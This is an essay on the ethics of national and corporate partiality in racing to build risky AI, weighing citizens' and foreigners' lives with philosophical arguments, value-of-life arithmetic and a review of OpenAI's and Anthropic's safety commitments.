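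Goodin's examples complicate this, because a government may ask its own citizens to accept dangers for the common good that it could not impose on foreigners. That is why the liability cap would have applied in Detroit but not across the border. So a government might be entitled to host a dangerous project even though the danger to its citizens is a reason not to. But it could defend the decision to them only if hosting the project made them better off as a group. If they could get the same medicines and cheap goods from a rival's system, the case for asking them to take the risk would be much weaker.

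The deaths of compatriots might also have no special weight. *Scope Restrictions, National Partiality, and War* argues that some relationships, including the one between compatriots, give people reasons to favour each other only in particular contexts or with respect to particular goods. You might owe a colleague extra help with a project without owing her priority in a shipwreck. The argument is meant to answer the objection that unlimited partiality would have alarming implications in war. If partiality toward compatriots covers only political goods, such as voting rights and public services, then the 80,000 additional deaths would matter enormously, but no more because the victims were compatriots. This seems hard to reconcile with the common belief that a state's first purpose is to protect its people's lives.

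### When the rival wins

The obligation supports a government's own project most clearly if a rival's success would leave the government's citizens under foreign domination. In that case, a rival system that worked as intended would give its controllers the power to dictate laws, seize property and punish dissent abroad. Even if nobody died, the citizens could no longer resist their new rulers or vote them out, and their own government is supposed to protect them from this. The 90% chance of success that made the gamble attractive to the rival is also the chance that these citizens would be subjugated.

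How much this counts depends partly on what is wrong with foreign rule. Miller gives the most direct answer, that nations have a claim to govern themselves. On this view, citizens would lose something even under a foreign ruler who kept them rich and safe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats wanting self-determination as one of the conditions for being a nation. A foreign ruler could also weaken what holds a nation together. McMahan's *The Limits of National Partiality* lists political institutions among these bonds, along with language, religion, customs and a common territory.

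Goodin's model requires more evidence. Critics suggested that it would require a poor country to volunteer as a colony of a rich one. Goodin replied that this would follow only if the country's people had no strong interest in national autonomy and the colonial power protected them instead of exploiting them. By the same reasoning, a government should try to prevent rule by a foreign AI power if the new rulers would neglect or exploit its citizens, or if the citizens care a great deal about governing themselves. If neither is true, the model gives the government little reason to object. This exception is likely to be narrow, because in most cases of foreign rule the rulers probably neglected or exploited people who cared a great deal about governing themselves.

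Blake and Nagel give the government a reason to resist foreign rule, because the new rulers would coerce its citizens without treating them as authors of the law. Their view also implies that if the rival won and forced these citizens to obey its laws, it would owe them the same justification it owes its existing subjects. That obligation would do little to protect people who had no means of enforcing it.

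Citizens might still not be safe if their own side won. Katzke and Futerman's warning about power at home applies here, because a government that used AI to entrench its rule over its own people would betray the obligation it cited when asking them to take the risk. Miller could not defend such a government by pointing out that its rulers were compatriots, since he values national identity partly for making democratic deliberation possible.

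A state owes this obligation to its citizens, not to its project, so national ownership matters only insofar as it affects them. The British government, for example, might conclude that Britons would be safest if an American project succeeded. Its obligation to them would then favour the American project over anything it could build itself. Similarly, if the American government expected its citizens to do equally well under a British success, this obligation would give it no reason to insist on an American one.

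These possibilities can be combined. Suppose each project has a 10% chance of extinction, a 10% chance of a disaster that mainly harms its host, and an 80% chance of success. Let *L* be how much worse a disaster at home is for a country's citizens than a disaster in the rival's country, and let *D* be how much worse the rival's success is for them than their own country's. Extinction cancels as before, so for the citizens

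value of own gamble − value of rival's gamble = 0.8*D* − 0.1*L*.

The obligation favours the state's own project if *D* is more than an eighth of *L*. If the citizens would be equally oppressed whoever won, *D* is zero and the obligation favours letting the rival go first. So when a government invokes its duty to protect its people, both the government and the people need a view about what it would do if it won.

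### Putting a price on the risk to citizens

Governments already have a method for weighing dangers to their own citizens against other costs. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply it to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. Longtermists argue for preventing extinction largely because enormous numbers of people might live in the future. In response, Shulman and Thornley show that a government would have reason to spend far more on prevention than it does now even if it counted only its own citizens.

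The method relies on the value of a statistical life. Economists estimate what people will pay to reduce a small risk of death, often by observing how much extra employers must pay workers to do dangerous jobs. If people will pay $700 on average to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, 10,000 of them will together pay $7 million to prevent one expected death. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, in a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

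Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as one that kills at least 5 billion people. The world has fewer than 9 billion, so if everyone is equally exposed, as they assume, each American would have at least a 5/9 chance of dying in it. They use the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates of the risks over the next century: 10% for an existential catastrophe from AI, 3% for one from engineered pandemics and 5% for a full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17%, or 1.85% per decade. On these figures, an American has about a 1% chance of being killed in such a catastrophe over the next ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

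They propose a package of measures, including better protective equipment, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. With an American population of 330 million, that saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation. At $7 million each, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. Shulman and Thornley then assume that all the costs come immediately and all the benefits come ten years later, and discount the benefits by 7% a year:

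$1.27 trillion ÷ 1.07¹⁰ ≈ $646 billion.

The package passes comfortably. About 80% of the benefit, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the package would pass even if the government ignored future generations. With assumptions the two consider more reasonable, including a reduction of 0.5 percentage points, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

The weakest input is the size of the reduction. Shulman and Thornley support the figure of 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a modest claim, but nobody has measured the effect. Ord's estimate for AI is also a judgment, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that the AI estimates are the most speculative of the three. The conclusion has some room for error, since the package would break even at a little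 under two-thirds of the assumed reduction.

### What the test implies for a risky national project

The arithmetic Shulman and Thornley use to value measures that reduce risk also applies to a project that creates it. A 10% chance of killing everyone amounts to 33 million expected American deaths. At the lowest value of a statistical life, $7 million, those deaths would cost $231 trillion, more than seven times what the American economy produces in a year. This figure is probably too low, because the method is designed for small risks. Someone who would accept $700 to face an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of death would probably not accept $700,000 to face a one-in-ten chance.

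A government comparing its project with a world in which nobody takes the gamble would therefore need to expect enormous benefits for its citizens. But if a rival will certainly go ahead at the same risk, the $231 trillion appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the rival would go ahead, and governments tend to assume it would when they justify their own programmes.

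If a state's project were riskier than its rival's, each additional 0.1 percentage points of extinction risk would mean 330,000 more expected American deaths, a loss valued at $2.3 trillion, or about $7,000 per citizen. A government that counted only deaths might find no benefit in preventing foreign domination to weigh against that loss, since domination need not kill anyone. But Shulman and Thornley also want governments to count what citizens would pay to uphold their moral commitments, and an official could similarly ask what Americans would pay to avoid foreign rule. If they would pay less than $7,000 each, a government acting for its citizens should not accept even 0.1 percentage points of additional risk to prevent it. Many people would surely pay more, though how much they *should* pay depends on how bad the rival's rule would be.

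A test that counts only citizens also justifies different levels of caution in different countries. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so the American government would ignore roughly 24 of every 25 deaths in an extinction. If the American and Chinese governments valued each citizen's life at the same sum, China's should be willing to pay over four times as much to avoid the same risk to humanity, because it has over four times as many citizens. In practice China's figure per life would be lower, because people with lower incomes will pay less for safety. Neither population nor income seems a good reason for a government to be more or less careful with everyone's lives. Shulman and Thornley note that there is a case for counting foreigners, and that the Biden administration did so when it estimated the harm from carbon emissions.

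Yet even a government that ignored foreigners would have reason to care about safety in its rival's laboratories. If the rival's project goes ahead, cutting its extinction risk by 0.1 percentage points saves as many Americans as the same cut in an American project would have. Similarly, Shulman and Thornley argue that a $1 trillion measure that reduces the risk by 0.1 percentage points is too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious assumptions, but worthwhile for a group of countries that split the bill. So an American government that cared only about Americans should sometimes pay for safety research that China can use, provided the research does not also make a Chinese victory more likely or more dangerous to Americans.

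## May a state put foreigners at risk for the sake of its citizens?

A government that builds a dangerous AI system while counting only its own citizens' deaths puts foreigners in danger. Most people judge that more harshly than a failure to help foreigners, such as spending the whole health budget at home. Kenya may buy medicines only for Kenyans, for example, but it must not test a risky medicine on Ugandans so that Kenyans can have it sooner. Several philosophers who accept some partiality toward compatriots think it stops being acceptable at roughly the point where a state endangers foreigners.

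### Helping and harming

*The bounds of nationalism* (Pogge, 1996) distinguishes two kinds of priority that people claim for their own country. "Common nationalism" means caring more about the survival and flourishing of one's own state, culture and compatriots. "Lofty nationalism" means caring more about whether one's own state is just, and about the wrongs its members suffer. Pogge argues that both priorities are limited in scope and that neither justifies today's inequalities between countries. His later work relies on a ranking of duties that he takes to be common sense. When the same amount is at stake, the duty not to harm others unduly comes first, and it protects foreigners as much as anyone else. Duties to help come after it, beginning with close relatives and ending with unrelated foreigners.

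The change from helping to harming can also be gradual. A parent may buy their own child an expensive present, even if spending the money on toys for poorer children would do more good. Most people also think that a parent who cannot save everyone may save their own child instead of two strangers. But a parent may not kill a stranger's child to get organs for two of their own. McMahan concludes from such cases that people have the most room for partiality when giving benefits, some when preventing harm, and much less when causing it. The limits are probably stricter for nations than for families.

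In the two-project case, an American official who prefers the American project does not increase the danger to a Kenyan. If we set responsibility aside, the choice is therefore more like distributing benefits than harming someone, and even people with a strict view of harm allow partiality when distributing benefits.

This holds only while the risks are equal and the rival would go ahead anyway. If the American project were slightly more dangerous, choosing it would expose the Kenyan to extra risk for the sake of Americans. If nobody else would take the gamble once America withdrew, the American project would create her entire 10% risk of death. Success could also harm her, for instance by entrenching Washington's rule over Kenya. In that case, the duty not to harm counts against the project even if the risks of extinction are equal.

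### When protecting someone endangers a bystander

A state that sees its project as a defence against a rival may reply that people in danger are allowed to shift some of that danger onto others. Hurka (2005), in *Proportionality in the Morality of War*, defends a limited version of this claim. He thinks the objection that governments may favour their citizens when giving benefits, but not when killing, proves too much. A father may not kill one stranger for organs even to save five daughters, so if the same ban covered war, an army could not foreseeably kill a few enemy civilians while saving many of its own.

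Hurka thinks the important distinction in war is between targeting people and harming them as a side effect. Suppose a man can save his daughter from an attacker only by throwing a grenade that will also kill an innocent bystander. Hurka thinks he may throw it, even if it kills somewhat more than one bystander. But the father may not kill as many strangers with the grenade as he could leave to die if he were only choosing whom to rescue. By analogy, Hurka thinks a government may give its own civilians somewhat more weight than enemy civilians whom it kills collaterally. He cannot say how much more, except that it is less than a government may give them in trade or immigration policy.

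Others disagree in both directions. Judith Jarvis Thomson, whom Hurka discusses, denies that people may kill a bystander even to save their own lives. Lazar, in *Associative Duties and the Ethics of Killing in War*, argues that duties to protect loved ones can help override the right to life of some of the people an army must kill to win.

An AI catastrophe would be a side effect, so Hurka's argument could apply if the project protects citizens from something serious enough. The rival's success might threaten only the citizens' political freedom. Richard Norman and David Rodin argue that protecting political freedom does not justify killing, since nobody may kill a man to keep him from blocking their vote. Hurka replies that a foreign takeover differs in ways that together justify a defensive war. It affects millions of people for many years, the invader threatens to kill those who resist,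 and citizens lose a political home. Most Canadians would feel this loss if the United States annexed Canada by force, even though the two cultures are similar.

Even so, Hurka doesn't think a state may defend its freedom however much harm that does. He finds it very hard to accept that NATO would have done nothing wrong by challenging the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 if it had known nuclear war would follow. A 10% chance of killing everyone seems closer to that case than to an ordinary war of defence.

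Hurka also argues that a state may count in a war's favour only the harm the war would prevent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many people compared the number of Afghan civilians killed with the 3,000 people who had died in America. Hurka points out that those 3,000 were already dead, so the relevant number was how many Americans the war would save. Similarly, a government may credit its AI project only with the harm it prevents. When the risks are equal, that means only the harm the rival's success would do.

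### Soldiers and foreign civilians

The closest detailed debate about shifting danger onto foreigners concerns soldiers. In 2005 the philosopher Asa Kasher and Major General Amos Yadlin argued that Israel need not endanger its soldiers to spare civilians in territory it does not control. *The Just Distribution of Harm Between Combatants and Noncombatants* (McMahan, 2010) discusses their two main arguments. The first is that a soldier is a citizen in uniform whose life is as precious as anyone's, so the state needs a compelling reason to risk it. The second is that a state must protect the people under its effective control, and foreign civilians near a battle abroad are not under its control.

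Kasher and Yadlin defended this view in a letter to The New York Review of Books in 2009, after Israel's war in Gaza. They accepted that an army must try to spare civilians, and pointed out that Israel had distributed leaflets and made more than 150,000 warning phone calls. But they denied that an army has to risk its soldiers' lives as well.

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer imagined that Hezbollah captures the Israeli kibbutz of Manara and that Israeli soldiers have to recapture it with civilians present, who might be Israelis or foreigners. According to *Three Problems with the “As-If” Thesis of Proportionality* (2014), Margalit and Walzer held that Israel should accept no more collateral damage among other civilians than it would accept among its own captured citizens. For example, soldiers under fire from a rooftop should try to get close enough to find out who is inside the building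 instead of calling for an air strike on it.

Margalit and Walzer also rejected the argument from effective control. An army never controls a place it still has to attack, but it does control how much risk it imposes and how much it accepts. In their example, Hezbollah controls Manara, and if soldiers must take risks for civilians there, they must also take risks for civilians elsewhere. Warnings are not enough, because some people are too old or sick to leave, or have nowhere to go.

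The political scientist Shlomo Avineri called this equivalence preposterous, because no elected leader could promise enemy civilians the care he owed his own. Margalit and Walzer replied that a state does owe its citizens more health care, education and protection from attack than it owes foreigners. It may also risk soldiers to rescue its citizens without having to do the same for foreigners. But they argued that nationality becomes irrelevant when the state itself creates the danger, which is also where Pogge sets the limit of partiality.

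McMahan also rejects Kasher and Yadlin's conclusion, because he doubts that a duty to protect someone can create a permission to harm others. Suppose his mother sends him on a dangerous errand and tells him to protect himself even if bystanders get hurt. Her duty to protect him does not allow him to do anything to bystanders that he could not do if he were an orphan. McMahan thinks the same is true of a state's duty to its citizens. If defending them would require greater sacrifices than the state may demand from its own people, it may not impose those sacrifices on foreigners instead.

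If McMahan is right, a special obligation may explain why a government prefers its own project, but it cannot excuse imposing extra danger on foreigners. His example doesn't quite fit a government that runs an AI project itself, because the mother has the duty but the son does the harm. Such a government is more like Hurka's father, who has the duty and also throws the grenade. McMahan's objection is stronger when a private company builds the system and appeals to its government's duty to protect the nation.

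Hurka thinks a state may favour its soldiers less than its civilians. Soldiers are citizens, which gives their state a reason to favour them, but volunteers have accepted a risk of death that foreign civilians have not. He thinks these considerations roughly balance, so a state should give its soldiers' lives and enemy civilians' lives about equal weight. He doubts that NATO met this standard in Kosovo, where its pilots stayed above 15,000 feet to avoid anti-aircraft fire and bombed less accurately as a result. A later letter to The New York Review of Books objected that most Israeli soldiers are conscripts, who did not choose a dangerous occupation. *Preferring One's Own Civilians* (2014) takes a middle position, on which some partiality is legitimate but soldiers must accept at least a non-trivial risk to spare foreign civilians.

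Even Kasher and Yadlin, who ask the least of the state, require it to make a serious effort to reduce harm to foreigners when this does not endanger its own people. An AI developer could make many such efforts, such as longer testing, which takes money and time but usually causes no deaths.

### Where an AI project differs from a war

The people in these arguments live near an enemy force. Kasher and Yadlin blame militants for fighting among civilians, and Hurka's attacker has to be stopped somehow. But bystander countries such as Kenya threaten neither side, and no one is hiding an AI project among their civilians. Hurka explicitly leaves neutral civilians out of his discussion. Frances Kamm has argued that soldiers should give more weight to harming neutrals than to harming their own civilians. Her view is controversial, but if anything neutrality seems to strengthen a person's claim not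 to be put in danger.

An AI project that risks human extinction endangers the state's own citizens as well as foreigners, whereas an army that calls in an air strike moves danger from its soldiers to foreigners. A government that runs such a project therefore appears to pass Margalit and Walzer's test automatically, since it cannot be more careless with foreigners than with its own people.

But passing the test in this way does not show that the risk is fair. A man who speeds through a town with his children in the car endangers both them and the pedestrians, though only his family benefits from arriving sooner. The test should therefore be what risk Americans would accept if success brought them only what it would bring Kenyans. If they would refuse the risk on those terms, it is hard to see why Kenyans should accept it.

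### What people say they would trade

Philosophers who accept some partiality in harming rarely say how much. Surveys give some idea of how much the public would accept. Sagan and Valentino (2017), in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran*, asked Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. The United States could continue a ground invasion that might kill 20,000 of its soldiers, or end the war with a nuclear strike on an Iranian city. Some respondents read that the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, and others read that it would kill 2 million.

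Scott Sagan told Stanford News (2017) that 60% of Americans would approve of killing 2 million Iranian civilians to avoid the invasion, or 100 civilians for each soldier saved. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that fewer than half preferred the strike that killed 2 million, though just over 59% said they would support a president who ordered it. That support was the same when the strike killed only 100,000.

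A larger follow-up, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), varied the number of soldiers at risk. It surveyed 2,957 American adults in 2024, about equally split between Democrats and Republicans. About 70% of answers favoured continuing the ground war. When 40,000 soldiers would otherwise die, support for a strike was 50% if it killed 100,000 civilians and 36% if it killed 2 million. But more than a fifth of respondents chose a strike to save only 100 soldiers. At that level, support changed little whether the strike killed 1,000 civilians per soldier saved or 20,000.

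These answers do not fit a fixed exchange rate between American and Iranian lives. Respondents were less willing to use the bomb to reduce American deaths from 20,000 to 12,000 than from 8,000 to zero, although it saved 8,000 soldiers either way. When respondents who had first seen only the strike that killed 2 million could reconsider with both strikes on offer, their support for using a nuclear weapon rose from 27.6% to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike, which one respondent called "kind of like a bargain", now looked moderate.

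A desire for revenge may also have affected the results. Truthout's *Survey Reveals Public Support for Nuclear Strikes* describes an earlier version of the scenario in which Iran had attacked an American aircraft carrier and killed 2,403 sailors. War on the Rocks quotes Sagan and Valentino's finding that more than 40% of Americans would kill 100,000 Iranians to avoid letting Ayatollah Khamenei remain as spiritual leader. A wish to save soldiers cannot explain that answer. We also cannot infer from hostility toward Iranians how Americans would treat people in a country they had no quarrel with.

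### What governments count

Climate policy is a closer parallel than bombing, because emissions harm distant countries as a side effect and harm the emitter's own citizens too. The social cost of carbon is an estimate, in dollars, of the damage done by one more ton of carbon dioxide. The Obama administration counted damage worldwide and arrived at about $50 a ton for emissions in 2020. The first Trump administration used the same discount rate but counted only damage inside the United States, and arrived at about $7. Biden returned to a global figure. In January 2025 the second Trump administration disbanded the group that produced the estimates, and in May the White House budget office told agencies not to put a dollar value on emissions unless a law required it.

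One method gives foreigners full weight and the other gives them none, so the sevenfold gap between them depends on how much of the damage happens abroad. It does not mean that any official thought an American was worth seven foreigners. The United States has switched between the two methods with each change of president, so it has not settled on a degree of partiality.

Even a settled practice would show only what people are willing to do to others. The Iranians described in the survey had no say in the answers, and foreigners have no vote on American carbon rules. The survey answers are especially poor evidence of what is permissible because they changed with the options offered, and a strike that kills 100,000 people cannot become acceptable because someone also proposes killing 2 million.

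How much more a government counts its own citizens than foreigners still matters when it considers taking extra risk. About one person in 25 is American, so even if each American counted twice as much as a foreigner, foreigners would account for about 92% of the weighted loss from extinction. Americans would make up half of the loss if they counted 24 times as much, and about four-fifths at the survey's rate of 100 to one. The modest partiality that Hurka defends would therefore barely change how careful the American government should be about extinction. To justify much less care, the government would need weights closer to the survey's.

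### Countries with no leading project

More than three-quarters of the world's people live outside the United States and China. A 10% chance of extinction means over 600 million expected deaths among them, and few of them have any influence over the projects that might cause it. A Kenyan could reasonably ask an American official why Kenyans should accept the risk.

The official would probably tell her that China will take the same risk if America does not, but a Chinese official can say the same about America. She could answer that the two governments might remove this danger by stopping together, and ask what either has done to find out whether the other would agree.

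If one project really will go ahead, she needs to know what its success would mean for Kenyans, not how much freer and richer it would make Americans. The official would have to show that Kenyans would do at least as well under an American success as under a Chinese one, by standards that Kenyans could accept. If they would do equally well, she has no reason to either object to the American preference or share it. If they would do worse, the official would need to offer something to make up the difference, such as guaranteed access to new medicines or enforceable limits on how America could use the system against other countries.

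She could also ask what the American government had given up to make the project safer. Margalit and Walzer expect an army to accept some danger to its own soldiers to protect people it might harm. An AI project could similarly launch later or let foreign inspectors examine its tests. A government that refuses because it might lose its lead is risking Kenyans' lives to avoid a disadvantage.

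## Does an AI company have any claim to favour its own project?

Most arguments for letting a state put its own people first assume that it has citizens, whom it protects, taxes and answers to. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shareholders, employees and customers instead, and usually a mission statement. The head of an AI company is not elected, so voters cannot remove them as they can an American official who risks their lives. If such a company would rather take a risk itself than have a rival take an equal one, its reason must come from its ties to its shareholders, employees and customers, or from a claim to be acting for its country or for everyone.

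### What a company shares with a state

Goodin's argument does not apply to an AI company, because no border makes OpenAI responsible for protecting anyone. Blake and Nagel's does not apply either, because a company cannot force people to obey laws. Hurka's appeal to a shared history does apply to a team of engineers. It gives them a reason to help a colleague who falls ill, but it is hard to see how it could give them a reason to want their employer to win.

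Shareholders have a firmer claim, because the company took their money on agreed terms. As with citizens, only their gains from success can count, though these could be large. Anthropic listed its shares on November 19, 2026, and Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* puts its value soon afterwards at around $1.3 trillion. Even if a rival's success would wipe out all of that value, preventing the loss would justify less than 0.06 percentage points of additional extinction risk, since by the earlier calculation 0.1 points costs Americans alone $2.3 trillion.

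Many shareholders would lose much less, because they own the rivals too. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, the index company MSCI added Anthropic to its global indexes eleven days after the listing, which forces index funds to buy it alongside Google and Microsoft. If the projects are equally risky, an executive may still count the shareholders' gain in favour of the company's own. But that reason rests purely on partiality, and it is weak compared with what the winner could do to everybody else.

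The law doesn't require executives at Anthropic or OpenAI to favour their own company's project. Anthropic and OpenAI's commercial arm are both public benefit corporations, so Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' profits against a stated public benefit and the interests of people their conduct affects. Directors may therefore put safety first. But only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that balance, which leaves the people at risk with no way to insist on it.

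A company may have a better claim than a state in one respect. It is a group of private people pursuing an aim, so it can more easily claim the freedom that Nagel gives his pianist. Some researchers have wanted to build a thinking machine since childhood. If somebody will build it anyway, at the same risk, their wish to build it themselves counts for something. But private freedom does not include acquiring power over people who never agreed to your ambitions. People can skip a pianist's concerts, but they might not be able to avoid the power of a company that succeeded in building powerful AI.

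### Who gave the company its role?

Executives tend to describe their duties as part of the job, and philosophers call such duties role obligations. In *Role Obligations* (1994), Michael Hardimon defines a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role and whose content is determined by the role's purpose. A nurse must look after the patients on her ward without having to show that they matter more than patients on another. Hardimon also thinks that people should be able to reflect on a role and judge that somebody ought to fill it.

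A role has moral weight only if the institution behind it is legitimate, since any organization can write job descriptions. The bookkeeper for an extortion racket has duties, a salary and colleagues who rely on him, but no moral reason to keep the racket solvent. An institution's legitimacy depends on the good it does and on whether the people under its power have authorized it or could reasonably accept it.

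A company that sells software may favour its own project, because willing parties sign the contracts and the company owes its investors honest management and its customers a working product. But those contracts cannot authorize anything the parties had no right to do themselves. Investors may not expose a Kenyan to a 10% risk of death for profit, so they cannot hire a manager to do it for them. Even if the manager adds nothing to the danger because a rival would go ahead anyway, success might give the company authority over outsiders, which no investor or customer can grant.

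Companies therefore tend to claim a larger role. Amodei, for instance, argues that democracies need to stay ahead of authoritarian states, and an American company can present its own success as serving that cause. A shipyard that builds submarines clearly acts for its country, because the government commissions the work, sets its terms and can cancel it. American AI companies have a looser relationship with their government. Desmarais (2026) recounts in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* that Anthropic refused in February to give the Trump administration unrestricted military access to its AI. The administration labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its assistant, Claude, while OpenAI signed a deal with the Department of War.

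Anthropic may have been right to refuse. But a company that overrides its government's wishes is acting on its own judgment of what the country needs, so it cannot also claim the government's mandate. A company that complies has a better claim to be acting for its government, but it also takes on people's doubts about what that government would do with powerful AI. Like the company that refuses, it has no mandate from people in other countries.

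An AI company might claim to favour its own project on humanity's behalf. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". A fiduciary, such as a trustee or guardian, holds power over other people's affairs and must use it for their benefit. Normally somebody appoints a trustee, the beneficiaries can demand accounts, and a court can replace a trustee who cheats them, but humanity has not appointed OpenAI and cannot dismiss it.

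The economist Milton Friedman made a similar complaint in *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970). He argued that an executive who spends company money on public purposes, such as cutting pollution by more than the law requires, is in effect a civil servant whom nobody elected. His complaint seems much stronger against an executive who chooses, on everyone's behalf, which 10% risk of extinction to run. Altman (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, appears to accept part of it. In *Our principles*, he wants democratic processes to settle key decisions about AI, so that they are "not just made by AI labs".

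If OpenAI held its power in trust for humanity, it would have to be indifferent between its own project and an equally good one elsewhere, since a trustee may not send the trust's business to his own firm just because it is his.

### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's Charter says the company would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI. OpenAI worried that a race late in AGI's development could leave no time for safety, so it wrote that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, "we commit to stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years.

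This rule in OpenAI's Charter is the most impartial that any company has written for the choice. It does not require the rival to make the same promise, and it would have OpenAI support another project that was ahead, even if the two were equally risky. OpenAI could still be partial in deciding which projects are "value-aligned", because the Charter does not specify whose values count and leaves OpenAI to judge. An American company could decide that no Chinese project qualified, or that no competitor did.

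In late 2026, it is unclear whether OpenAI's promise to step aside still holds. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. But Altman's principles, published in April, contain no such promise, and in June OpenAI (2026) said those principles guide its work. Altman writes only that he expects periods when OpenAI will have to collaborate with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems before going further. Desmarais concludes that OpenAI will no longer step aside.

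OpenAI has dropped other safeguards from the same period. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the Charter promise together with a cap on shareholders' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous for unlimited profit. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Gioino (2026) notes in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company also removed the word "safely" from the statement. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the 2024 version, a single sentence about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity.

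A mission that a company can rewrite by itself is a poor source of obligation, even though the company may have good reasons to revise it. Thomas Hobbes pointed out in *Leviathan* that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because he can release himself whenever he likes. Such a mission therefore cannot establish a duty to put humanity first or a right to put the company first.

### Rules that depend on what rivals do

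In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how the company handles the most serious risks from its models. OpenAI says in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, "we may adjust our requirements". It would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew immediate criticism.

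The clause depends on what other developers do, and any developer could adopt it, so its wording is impartial. How much it permits depends on the type of danger. If a rival's model already helps anyone who asks to make a pathogen, a second model with the same flaw may add little risk. With loss of control, however, two systems that each have an independent 10% chance of killing everyone create a combined chance of 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%. A company that honestly applied the test of overall risk could not justify adding that danger by pointing to a rival's recklessness. But OpenAI itself judges whether it meets the test. In 2026 OpenAI still called the framework the foundation of its approach to serious risks, but it also planned that August to rewrite its safety rules, so the clause may be changed or dropped.

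Anthropic's commitment to delay depends on its lead over competitors and on their precautions. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* used to commit it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0 (2026), which took effect on February 24, drops that commitment. If Anthropic has a highly capable model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until "we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make strong safety arguments, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. It makes no commitment to delay in a close race with a careless competitor.

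Anthropic defends the change in impartial terms. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe. This argument works only if the rivals are more dangerous. If a rival were just as safe, the argument would give Anthropic no reason to prefer its own project, because a pause would only hand that rival the lead.

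The policy would nevertheless leave Anthropic free to continue. Suppose two companies are equally far along, each with a 10% chance of killing everyone. Neither has a significant lead, and neither could claim to have contained the risk, so no commitment to delay applies. The rule depends on other developers, and it leaves room for partiality in a close race because Anthropic itself decides whether its lead is significant. Close races are also likely. *Pariul riscant al Anthropic în plină cursă globală pentru inteligența artificială* (Dima, 2026) reports Anthropic's own view that only a few months often separate the leading American developers.

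Holden Karnofsky, who pushed for the change, acknowledges in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had taken the old policy as Anthropic "binding ourselves to the mast", but points out that the policy always included language about revising commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. A commenter replied that Anthropic could have stated this condition directly, and that moving from an unconditional policy to a conditional one was a massive change.

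Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on. If he is right, the company had a special obligation to those people, which counted against pressing ahead and which only they could have waived. But GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes a defect in the old rule. Crossing a capability threshold would have triggered very burdensome safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one.

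The lead condition was still in version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated July 2026, which adds that the company would strongly consider pausing in other cases. In November the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had activated part of the policy, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). At the end of that month Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models and delayed the start of its next large training run from November to January. It did not make this conditional on rivals doing the same, which was more cautious than its lead condition requires.

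Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic can check the original date, and that the company kept releasing products on schedule. Before the listing, Anthropic had warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The six-week delay is modest evidence of what Anthropic would do if stopping meant losing the race.

The Charter and Anthropic's policy would work better together. Under the Charter, a company would give way when it is behind, and under Anthropic's policy, it would slow down when it is well ahead. If two companies followed both rules, the one behind would help the leader, which would then have no close competitor and would have to make its system safe before continuing. If only one rule applied, a company in a close race could usually find a reason to keep going.

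### The founders of OpenAI and the people they feared

Musk v. OpenAI, the lawsuit Elon Musk filed in 2024 against the company he had helped found, made some of the founders' early correspondence public. In May 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that he saw almost no prospect of stopping humanity from developing AI, and that he would therefore rather someone other than Google developed it first. Any group outside Google would have satisfied that preference, so it was not yet partiality toward his own project. He and Musk had founded OpenAI by the end of that year.

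By September 2017 OpenAI's founders were negotiating over a for-profit company and who would control it. Ilya Sutskever, writing for himself and Greg Brockman, reminded Musk of Musk's fear that Demis Hassabis, who led Google's DeepMind, could use AGI to create a dictatorship. Sutskever shared that fear and concluded that OpenAI should not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator either. He also asked Altman why the title of chief executive mattered so much to him.

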